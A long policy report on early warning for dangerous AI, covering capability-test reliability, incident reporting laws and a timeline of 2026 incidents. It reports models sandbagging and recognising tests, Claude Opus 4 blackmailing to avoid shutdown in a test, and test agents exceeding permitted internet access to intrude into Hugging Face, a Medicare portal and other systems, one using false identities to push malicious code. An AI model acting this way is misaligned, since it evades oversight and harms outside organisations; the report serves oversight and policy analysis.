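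Requiring two positive results removes nine tenths of the false alarms, but it nearly doubles the number of dangerous models that get through. These figures are illustrative, since nobody knows the real error rates or how many models are dangerous. They still suggest using different rules for different steps. One positive result could be enough for an AI security institute to ask the developer for more tests, while telling foreign governments to prepare could require two.

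In practice, the two tests' errors would be correlated. Tests run by the same staff with the same software share weaknesses, and a model that hides an ability in one test may hide it in the other. In the worst case, the second test repeats every mistake of the first, and the regime still produces 1.6 true alarms and 1.8 false ones a year, at twice the cost. If half of the harmless models that fail the first test also fail the second, the regime would produce 0.9 false alarms a year, five times the number in the table.

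### How tests miss what a model can do

Testers can measure only the abilities they manage to elicit, or draw out, from a model, and the results can depend heavily on their method. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev et al., 2024) reports solving 95% of a set of student-level hacking challenges with ordinary prompting, standard software tools and repeated attempts. Two earlier teams had reported 29% and 72%. Some of the gap probably came from differences between the models, but an official who saw only the 29% result would have badly underestimated what such systems could do.

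Developers have the same difficulty with their own models. Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, could choose the best moments for rare harmful actions. According to the blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, the company conceded that it had under-elicited the model's abilities so badly that it had less confidence in the result, and it had no replacement test. thezvi advised assuming that future models have this ability, which is sensible for a trigger because a developer could otherwise stay below the threshold by testing badly.

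Even a well-run test can be very imprecise near the frontier, where testers have few tasks hard enough to be informative. METR estimated in late 2025 that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks of about 4 hours and 49 minutes, but the upper limit of the estimate was over 20 hours, more than four times as long. METR blamed the limited test data, as reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. In the worked example, the trigger sits at a quarter of the dangerous level, so with an error that large, a model measured at the trigger could already be dangerous. The estimate also depends heavily on the success rate chosen, and it fell to 27 minutes when the rate was 80%.

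Some models can tell when they are being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked models to judge which came from tests and which from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, and people scored 0.92. Later models have probably narrowed the gap. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic wrote in its August 2026 risk report that its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

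A model that recognises a test could deliberately do badly on it, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic's report suggests that a model might do this because it is reluctant to behave dishonestly, as some tests require, or because it wants to avoid closer monitoring or improve its chances of release. To check for sandbagging in Opus 4.6, Anthropic had another model grade a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests. The company argued that a model that sandbagged would probably mention it at least once in its written reasoning. thezvi objects that this assumption could fail for the models that matter most. The objection is fair, because a model that can plan to hide an ability may also leave the plan out of its written reasoning.

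*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor and colleagues, 2025), by a team that included researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute, tested whether sandbagging could be detected. One group trained five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and a second group tried to identify those models but could not do so reliably. Training the sandbagging models on a single correct example of the task restored their full performance. The same training sometimes improved the honest models too, so it was a poor way to tell which models were sandbagging. That matters less for a capability trigger, because officials need to know what a model can do and can leave open why it did badly at first.

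Warnings can also overstate a danger. In May 2025 Anthropic gave models access to a fictional user's emails, which revealed an affair and a plan to shut the model down. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair. The researchers had repeatedly closed off the model's other options until it resorted to blackmail, but most news coverage left this out. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes this test and a critical report that the UK institute published that July. The institute wrote that many tests for scheming relied on anecdotes, lacked control conditions and led to exaggerated interpretations. The researchers replied that they were looking for the worst a model could do, and did not claim that it would behave that way in normal use.

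A contrived test can show that a model has an ability, which is enough for a capability trigger. It is weak evidence of how often the model will use that ability unprompted, so a government that received the result would also need to see how the testers got it. Small choices matter even in simpler tests. According to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Anthropic has warned that scores can change depending on whether questions are multiple-choice and how the answers are arranged.

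### What outside reviewers found

In October 2026 METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, misalignment in its models posed a low risk of catastrophe. The review relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it, but redacted nothing.

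The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. They also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

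If a model is safe mainly because it lacks certain capabilities, its successors may not be, and capability tests have to detect when they gain those capabilities. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) warned that Anthropic might be overconfident about how its models tend to behave and how well it could monitor them, partly because the models might recognise tests. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated AI research.

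The November review showed how hard it can be to tell whether a model has crossed a line. METR's central estimate of the speed-up, 1.9, was just below the doubling in Anthropic's threshold for automated research, but the confidence interval extended well above and below 2. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the July models had been low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further in a comment quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writing that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" already looked crossed.

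A warning regime needs a rule for such cases before they arise. If it requires proof that the true figure is above 2, the warning will almost always come late. Requiring a report as soon as the interval includes 2 would produce more false alarms, but it would tell other governments about the uncertainty while they still had time to prepare. Because lead times have become so short, the earlier report seems better.

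Other experts could not fully check METR's figures because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that a sceptic of rapid self-improvement thought the published version was missing too much, and Cotra also called for far more concrete evidence. McCandlish's concern about helping competitors is reasonable for a public report, but it is a weaker reason to withhold the same details from a government office that can keep them secret.

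### Models in private use and models nobody can recall

A test at public release can come too late, because a developer may have used the model internally for months. The speed-up that METR measured came largely from unreleased models that were already in internal use. Anthropic finished training one in July 2026, another in August or September and a third in September or October, and had not released any of them when METR reported. With three new models in about four months, a quarterly test could miss one. A trigger should therefore apply from a model's first substantial use inside the company, and developers should also run quick tests during training.

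METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) argues that assessing a whole company at regular intervals is more promising than testing each model as it goes on sale. Regular assessments would cover internal models and the ways staff use them. But at the pace measured in November, the assessments would have to be frequent, or a major new model would have to trigger an extra one.

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and nobody can recall them afterwards. A warning can therefore prevent their spread only if it arrives before release, even if the first attack is a year away. After release, a warning can only help other countries strengthen their defences.

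Testers of an open model also have to allow for what other people will do to it. Ansari (2026) notes in *Beyond Training* that fine-tuning, or further training on new examples, can remove a model's safeguards. Users can also give the model tools and memory, or let it make many attempts at each problem. According to Ansari, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴ in a model that compensates with more computation during use. A fair test would therefore try the model without its safeguards, with good tools and ample computing power, and add a margin for methods not yet invented.

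A report about a closed model's capability could give governments early warning. If developers of open models reach the same capability some months later, governments could use the report to estimate how long they have before anyone can download a model with that capability.

### Combining different kinds of evidence

Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and that developers may simply have trained their models to do well on the tests. The specialists surveyed by Schuett and colleagues also thought that the limits of current evaluations make capability thresholds hard to set and check. But if governments waited for better science before using capability triggers, they would have no warning in the meantime.

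Imperfect tests can still be useful if they fail for different reasons. Nuclear inspectors have long assumed that someone may be trying to fool them. A state might replace missing fuel with dummy assemblies, falsify its records or borrow material from another site for an inspection. Inspectors therefore check records, measure material, review surveillance systems and take environmental samples. A dummy assembly might pass a count but would be much harder to get past a radiation measurement.

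After a positive test, a less accurate sign of a different kind can be more useful than a second test that repeats the first one's errors. In the earlier example, a model that tests positive has a 47% chance of being over the line (1.6 of 3.4 alarms), and a second test with the same errors leaves that chance at 47%. Suppose officials also see a cruder sign, such as a sudden rise in the work that staff hand over to the model, which appears with 60% of dangerous models and 20% of the others. If its errors are unrelated to those of the test, the chance rises to 73%.

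For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their best internal models and to unpublished information. METR combined benchmark results with public information about how AI performs in real work and with open-ended challenges, which included hacking METR's own infrastructure. It also considered the absence of evidence that would be expected if the models were more capable. A model could deliberately lower its own test scores, but it would have far less control over what thousands of users reported. But participation was voluntary, and a company could leave without public notice.

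Some of the extra evidence is weak too. Anthropic employees using its most capable internal model told METR that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR gathered these figures from informal polls and interviews, and people judge their own speed badly. In a 2025 experiment by METR, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. A few months earlier, the Anthropic employees had reported a gain half as large with Mythos 5. That rise is more informative than the 12-fold figure, because a constant tendency to exaggerate would affect both answers equally.

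## What must AI developers report to governments after an incident?

A government can warn others about an AI incident only if it knows about it. The company that built or ran the system usually finds out first, so the laws on what companies must report largely determine what an international warning can contain. As of July 2025, only China and the European Union had adopted reporting duties for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025). California's law took effect in January 2026, and laws in New York and Illinois will take effect on 1 January 2027.

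### California and New York

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* define a "critical safety incident" in almost identical words. Both list four events:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
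3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to elicit it does not count.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

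Three of the four categories therefore require actual harm. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the most capable model in California, SB 53 would not require the developer to report the theft unless it led to an injury or a catastrophe. The imagined Danish intrusion would probably not have to be reported under either law, since nobody was hurt and one shipping company is unlikely to lose $1 billion.

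The fourth category doesn't require harm, but it covers only deception aimed at the developer. *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion piece in Eurasia Review, describes an agent that the UK's AI Security Institute was testing in July 2026. The agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to press a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. On those facts, neither state law would require a report, because the agent was deceiving an outsider and did no damage.

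The definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful activity of the federal government. An accident with a model that the American military was using lawfully would therefore not count as a catastrophic risk that had materialised, though it could still count as an incident if loss of control of the model injured someone.

California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. New York gives them 72 hours, starting when they determine that an incident has occurred or learn enough to reasonably believe that one has. The second starting point stops a company from delaying the report with a long internal inquiry. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both states require the developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

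The reports can be very short. The reporting forms must cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain description and whether the company was using the model internally. Neither law requires the forms to cover which other countries the incident might affect, which a foreign government would want to know. Large developers must also send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries could alert officials to a danger before any incident, but only if the company has assessed it.

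California's reporting section, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, lets officials send incident reports to the state legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. Foreign governments are not on the list, so a report could reach Denmark only if the federal government forwarded it. New York's looser wording allows transfers to "other governmental entities". That could include a foreign ministry, but the Act is not explicit, and a state office would probably leave the decision to the federal government, which conducts foreign relations.

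Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor with access to a company's logs might find incidents that the company never reported.

### The European Union and China

The EU defines a serious incident more broadly, as anything that leads directly or indirectly to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". Article 73 separately requires providers of high-risk systems, such as recruitment software, to report them to national regulators.

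The code of practice for general-purpose AI sets specific deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". A developer that signs it has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Each period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved. The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

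The five-day category expressly includes theft of a model's weights, even if nobody is injured. But the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, so it is subject to the general duty in the Act but has no fixed deadlines. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

China's deadlines are much shorter, but they come from general cybersecurity rules. Since November 2025, most network operators have had four hours to report an incident graded "relatively major" or worse, and operators of critical infrastructure have had one hour. A leak of more than a million people's personal data qualifies, as does a direct loss of more than 5 million yuan. Grading does not depend on whether an AI system exceeded its instructions, so a loss of control counts only if it causes damage of this kind. Wei and Heim note that a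 separate rule from August 2023 requires providers of generative AI to report "illegal content" to the government. Those reports mainly serve censorship and would rarely help another country.

| | European Union | California | New York (from January 2027) | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who reports** | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Same as California | Network operators |
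| **To whom** | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Provincial cyberspace office; sector regulator and police for critical infrastructure |
| **What counts** | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, infrastructure disruption, rights breaches; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | Injury from stolen or altered weights or loss of control; catastrophic harm; some deception of the developer | Same as California | Cybersecurity incidents above set levels of damage |
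| **Deadline** | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | 15 days; 24 hours if life is at risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is at risk | 4 hours; 1 hour for critical infrastructure |
| **Near misses** | No, except as background to a serious incident | Only some deception of the developer | Same as California | No |
| **Maximum penalty** | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation, large developers only | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation, large developers only | Set by other laws |
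| **Passing reports abroad** | Yes, to regulators in countries with a confidentiality arrangement | Not among the listed recipients | Unclear | No specific provision |

Of the four, only the European Union expressly allows officials to share confidential reports with foreign regulators. But the two sides must already have a confidentiality arrangement, which they could not negotiate during a fast-moving incident.

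A developer that has trained a frontier model but earns less than $500 million a year has the same duty to report incidents in California and New York as a larger developer, but neither state's law fines it if it does not report.

### The gap in Washington

The United States is home to most of the leading developers but has no federal law that specifically requires them to report AI incidents. Several bills would change that. The broadest is the AI Incident Reporting Act, which the Republican congressman Nathaniel Moran introduced in June 2026. The Commerce Department would decide which models are dangerous enough to cover, and their developers would have seven days to report a problem. Reportable problems include a model's attempts to evade oversight or resist shutdown, theft of weights, and capabilities that could enable attacks on critical infrastructure, according to Gladewater Mirror's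 *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. Developers would therefore have to report dangerous capabilities as well as incidents, and most of the events on the list require no injury. The department would have 48 hours to tell congressional leaders about the most serious ones.

The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would also require incident reports. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that it would replace the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois with federal rules, and that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. By 1 December Trahan was rewriting the bill and might proceed without Obernolte. The new version would override only weaker state laws and expand incident reporting, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau,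 Frame and colleagues, 2026). The bill's chances improved when the Democrats won majorities in both houses in November, but President Trump has opposed federal AI legislation.

A narrower Senate bill would require incident reporting through Pentagon contracts. According to the Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026), large AI suppliers would have 72 hours to report anything that presents an acute national security risk, including theft and sabotage of models. The Defense Secretary would have to inform Congress within a week. A supplier could avoid the reporting requirement by giving up its military contracts.

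In the meantime the White House has relied on a voluntary accord, which Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and use, an internal team to check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to receive everyone's reports. The accord does not require anyone to send those reports to a government. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* points out that it also carries no penalties and does not oblige companies to publish their audits.

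*Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) quotes Trump as telling reporters, "They're going to be policing each other." The accord may improve safety inside the companies, and its signatories accepted that the measures might eventually become law. But it adds almost nothing to a warning regime, because an audit's finding of a serious failure may go no further than the company's own directors.

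### The October guidance on control incidents

Two and a half weeks later, three federal agencies published guidance that does ask companies to tell the government. They were the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency. The guidance lists ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. It uses the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence".

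The guidance defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set on its task, or the operator's means of oversight. A near miss is an event that fell short of a control incident but posed a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) explains that the AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas in an ordinary cybersecurity incident the computer system is the target. A control incident need not involve hacking, and could be an agent making an unauthorised payment or contacting an outsider without permission.

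These definitions are much closer to what a warning regime needs than the ones in state law, because they require no injury and include near misses. But they cover only "uninstructed" actions. If an attacker hides instructions in a web page and the agent follows them, or if someone has built a backdoor into the model, the agent's actions count as instructed under the guidance, so the event is not a control incident.

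The distinction between instructed and uninstructed actions makes sense for engineers, who need to fix different things in each case, but it works badly for early warnings. Danish officials looking at traffic from Singapore could not tell whether anyone had instructed the agent, and the developer might need days to find out. A warning rule could keep the distinction but presume that an action was uninstructed until the developer shows otherwise.

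Under the guidance, companies should notify the parties whose systems an agent compromised, meet any existing legal duties, and then share details of control incidents and near misses with NIST and the NSA. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga objects that the guidance is written for AI laboratories and leaves their victims exposed. This is partly unfair, since the steps for laboratories do include notifying victims. But the guidance has little advice for a hospital or ministry that finds a strange agent in its network, which is often where the first evidence of an international incident will be.

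NIST is considering adding a new part on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions to its main incident-response guide, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. It also plans to examine what technical evidence organisations should share with one another.

### A common format for reports

Governments will struggle to compare similar events if they collect different facts about them. In February 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, published a common reporting framework for AI incidents. It has 29 criteria, most of them optional, including the harm and its severity, the people affected, the industry, and the model and its task. The framework builds on OECD definitions, under which an AI incident leads to actual harm and an AI hazard could plausibly lead to harm.

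A shared form makes reports easier to compare, but each jurisdiction's rules determine which incidents developers must report. Suppose thieves steal the weights of one model from a developer in Paris and another from a developer in San Francisco, and nobody is hurt. The French developer, if it had signed the EU code, would have to report the theft within five days, while the Californian developer would have no such duty under SB 53. Someone comparing the official records could wrongly conclude that only Europe had a problem with theft. The OECD framework is also voluntary, and China is not an OECD member.

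The OECD also runs a public monitor that collects incidents and hazards from the news. It helps identify trends, but it cannot include failures that companies keep private. The Eurasia Review article suggests that governments agree on a short record for events in which an agent exceeds its limits. The record would list the agent's original task and tools, what it did beyond the task, the evidence, how the operator contained it, the effects on others, and the conditions for restarting. It would separate observed behaviour from guesses about the agent's intent. This record seems better suited to an urgent warning than the OECD's longer list, because responders could use nearly every item immediately.

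### What other industries do

Wei and Heim compared incident reporting in nine American industries where accidents can kill: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They describe each system by seven design choices:

- **Policy goal:** learning from failures, or holding someone accountable for them.
- **Actors:** who submits reports and who receives them.
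- **Type of incident:** safety, rights or security.
- **Level of risk:** a hazard that exists in a system, a situation that exposes it, a near miss or actual harm.
- **Enforcement:** voluntary or mandatory.
- **Anonymity:** whether the reporter's identity is open, confidential or hidden from everyone.
- **Follow-up:** sharing the information, publishing it, auditing the company or taking regulatory action.

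Few incident reporting systems try to serve both learning and accountability, because the two goals require conflicting designs. Engineers report their mistakes more freely if nobody will punish them, while a regulator that wants accountability needs names and penalties. Wei and Heim suggest separate systems for the two purposes. New York's law combines them. Its office collects reports and publishes lessons, but must also consider sending reports to the attorney general, who can sue developers under the same law.

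Aviation's experience also supports collecting reports from many sources. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers, including pilots, flight attendants and air traffic controllers. One study estimated that the FAA's systems capture 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of those reports and added information to another 7%. For AI, the equivalent sources would be cloud providers, companies that build products on a model, outside testers and victims. California and New York both let members of the public report, but state offices have to review only developers' reports.

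Independent databases of AI incidents already exist, run mainly by volunteers and nonprofits. Wei and Heim consider them a good start but find that they lack industry support and often lack details engineers would need. Eight of the nine industries also had other reporting systems. The whole comparison calls for caution because AI developers, unlike the nine industries, have not had decades to agree on what an accident is.

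### How much should developers have to report?

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours limited regulation, argues for narrow reporting duties in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025). He says sweeping requirements would burden companies and produce little useful information, and that reports could invite lawsuits. He would focus reporting on critical incidents involving very specific capabilities. The missile launch notices have lasted a long time, which suggests that narrow rules are also easier to follow.

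Supporters of broader reporting reply that a single company cannot see patterns across the industry. In the same article, The Future Society argues that companies could find common causes by comparing incidents, and that a record of taking part would help them show in court that they had acted reasonably. Sean McGregor, who founded one of the independent databases, adds that people trust aviation partly because the government counts accidents and can calculate how safe flying is per mile. AI has no comparable figure, and producing one would require measuring how much people use the systems as well as counting harmful incidents.

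The Future Society proposes a compromise in which developers must report grave events, such as deaths or threats involving weapons of mass destruction, and may choose to report near misses. This division is reasonable for learning from incidents, but it sorts events mainly by how much harm they have done, and governments need warning of some events before they do any. Stolen model weights, for example, are just as dangerous before anyone uses them. The short list that Gomez and colleagues propose would be a better basis for mandatory reports because it does not depend on proof of harm, and reporting less serious near misses could remain voluntary. The list would probably generate few reports, which answers most of Thierer's objection.

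### What is known about reports so far

Very little about these incident reports is public. California exempts them from its public records law. Its first annual summary is not due until January 2027, and New York's is due a year later. Both will contain only anonymised totals, and New York's must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets or national security. A low total could mean that few incidents happened, that few met the definition or that companies did not report them.

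Most of what outsiders know comes from the companies' own announcements. By the Mitiga executive's count, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases between July and October 2026 of agents taking unauthorised actions during training or testing. The executive thinks the true number is probably above 80. About half of the disclosed cases reached an outside party.

Other countries have even less incident information to share. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August 2026 and found that fewer than 30% (at most seven) had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

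## Who found out, and when, in the AI incidents of 2026?

Between July and September 2026, the public learned that AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had entered outside organisations' systems during training or tests. No law clearly required the companies to report these intrusions, so they are a good test of what voluntary disclosure achieves. The July intrusion at Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models and datasets, became public first, but several of the others had happened earlier.

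### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous agent system had entered part of the company's infrastructure earlier that week. The company did not know who was running the agents or which model powered them, so it went to the police. Its staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The staff then used an open-weight model on their own machines.

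The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing its models' hacking ability. In its technical report, OpenAI dates the intrusion to 11–13 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later its monitoring raised an alert about strange activity in its research systems. On 20 July the two companies compared findings and realised that they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced its role the next day.

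Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed earlier chances to act. In late May, an internal team saw agents using internet access they were not supposed to have. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. After another alert on 5 July, staff took a compromised internal service offline, and hacking tests resumed two days later. A near-miss report on 5 July would have come six days before the intrusion, although it might not have identified Hugging Face as a target.

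The details came out slowly. As of 24 July, neither company had given the exact date of the attack, and other AI executives were pressing OpenAI for more information, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI (2026) later updated its announcement to disclose that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services. The full technical report appeared on 26 August.

### Government systems in Australia and the United States

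The Australian intrusion happened on 18 June, more than three weeks before the one at Hugging Face. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It read some non-public files, but the government believes it accessed no personal information. OpenAI found the intrusion on 11 August, during a review of old test runs prompted by the Hugging Face intrusion. It attributed the further month's delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

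OpenAI then sent an email to an inbox where members of the public report security flaws. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament to show how slowly the warning moved through the government. With dates from other reports, the sequence is:

- **10 September, 2.42 am:** The email reached Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare.
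- **11 September, 2.12 pm:** Staff read it during a daily check of the inbox, almost 36 hours later.
- **15 September:** The agency confirmed the flaw and told the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles cyber defence.
- **17 September:** The news reached the responsible minister, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's agent hacked into an Australian government website*.
- **19 September:** By this date the Prime Minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute all knew.
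- **22 September:** Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026).
- **24 September:** Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the intrusion.

Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke later said that attackers now exploit a newly found flaw within about 10 hours. The email describing an open flaw in a government server went unread for more than three times that long. The warning could more easily have been given in person about a week before the email, when the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Marles said that Altman did not mention the intrusion. OpenAI's security team had known about it for roughly three weeks by then, but it is not public whether Altman knew.

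Less is known about the American cases. Transluce, a nonprofit research group, found that OpenAI agents had probed a digital library at the University of New Mexico on 25 and 26 May and Data USA, a site that presents federal statistics, on 28 May. Neither attempt seems to have succeeded, though an agent flooded the university's server with requests. OpenAI said it had already contacted both organisations, but the date is unknown. An Indian Express editorial, *AI safety cannot be left to Silicon Valley*, lists the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) among dozens of institutions from which OpenAI agents tried to get information, but does not say when this happened or when the SEC found out.

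### Anthropic, Google, Meta and the British tests

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July. By the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which its models had entered real organisations' systems. It contacted all three organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July. By then it had reached two of them, and neither had noticed anything.

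The first search missed a fourth incident, which happened in January. Anthropic found it in August while gathering transcripts for METR, the outside evaluator. Anthropic disclosed the incident on 9 September, after a wider search of about 481 million transcripts, and said it had notified everyone affected.

Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May, according to bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*. Anthropic's January incident was earlier, although the Ukrainian site calls Google's the first known case of its kind. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had broken into another company's systems during testing. In the Google and Meta cases, it is unclear who noticed the intrusions and when the victims found out.

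In the British case, a government body, the AI Security Institute, ran the tests. In July it gave agents a hacking challenge with some safeguards disabled. The agents took 19 unauthorised actions in the real world, spread across 10 of 122 runs. One was the attempt to slip malicious code into an open-source project. The institute found no resulting harm and published its account on 4 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) identifies the model as Claude Mythos 5 and notes that the institute had deliberately given it internet access. Because of that access and the disabled safeguards, the figure of 10 in 122 is not a failure rate for commercial products, as Eurasia Review points out.

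| Incident | When it happened | Who noticed first | When the developer or tester told the victim | When a government heard | When the public learned | Did an AI law require a report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face | 20 July | By 16 July, from Hugging Face | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | Probably not |
| OpenAI: Medicare portal | 18 June | OpenAI, 11 August | 10 September | 10 September | 24 September | Probably not |
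| OpenAI: University of New Mexico and Data USA | 25–28 May | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | September | Probably not |
| OpenAI: SEC | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Anthropic: first three | Earliest in April | Anthropic, by 24 July | 27 July for two; the third by 9 September | Unknown | 30 July | Probably not |
| Anthropic: fourth | January | Anthropic, August | By 9 September | Unknown | 9 September | Probably not |
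| Google: three companies | May | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | By late September | Unknown |
| Meta: one company | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | August | Unknown |
| UK institute's tests | July | The institute | Unknown | July or early August, through the institute | 4 August | No |

The Medicare intrusion is the only incident in which an agent is known to have entered another country's government systems. No published account mentions the US government warning Australia's, although the two are close allies. It is also unknown whether American officials knew of the intrusion before Australia did. Anthropic has not named the victims in its incidents or their countries, so some of those incidents may also have crossed borders.

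### How the delays compare with the legal deadlines

Because the legal deadlines generally start at discovery, the table counts the time before it separately.

| Incident | From the event to the developer's discovery | From discovery to telling the victim |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 7–9 days | Same day |
| Medicare portal | 54 days | 30 days |
| Anthropic's April incident | 85–114 days | 3 days, if it could reach the victim |
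| Anthropic's January incident | 6–8 months | At most 39 days |

OpenAI told Hugging Face well within New York's future 72-hour limit, and Anthropic contacted its first three victims in about 72 hours. OpenAI's email to Australia came 15 days after California's 15-day deadline would have passed, and 27 days after New York's. However, a developer could meet either state's deadline without telling Australia.

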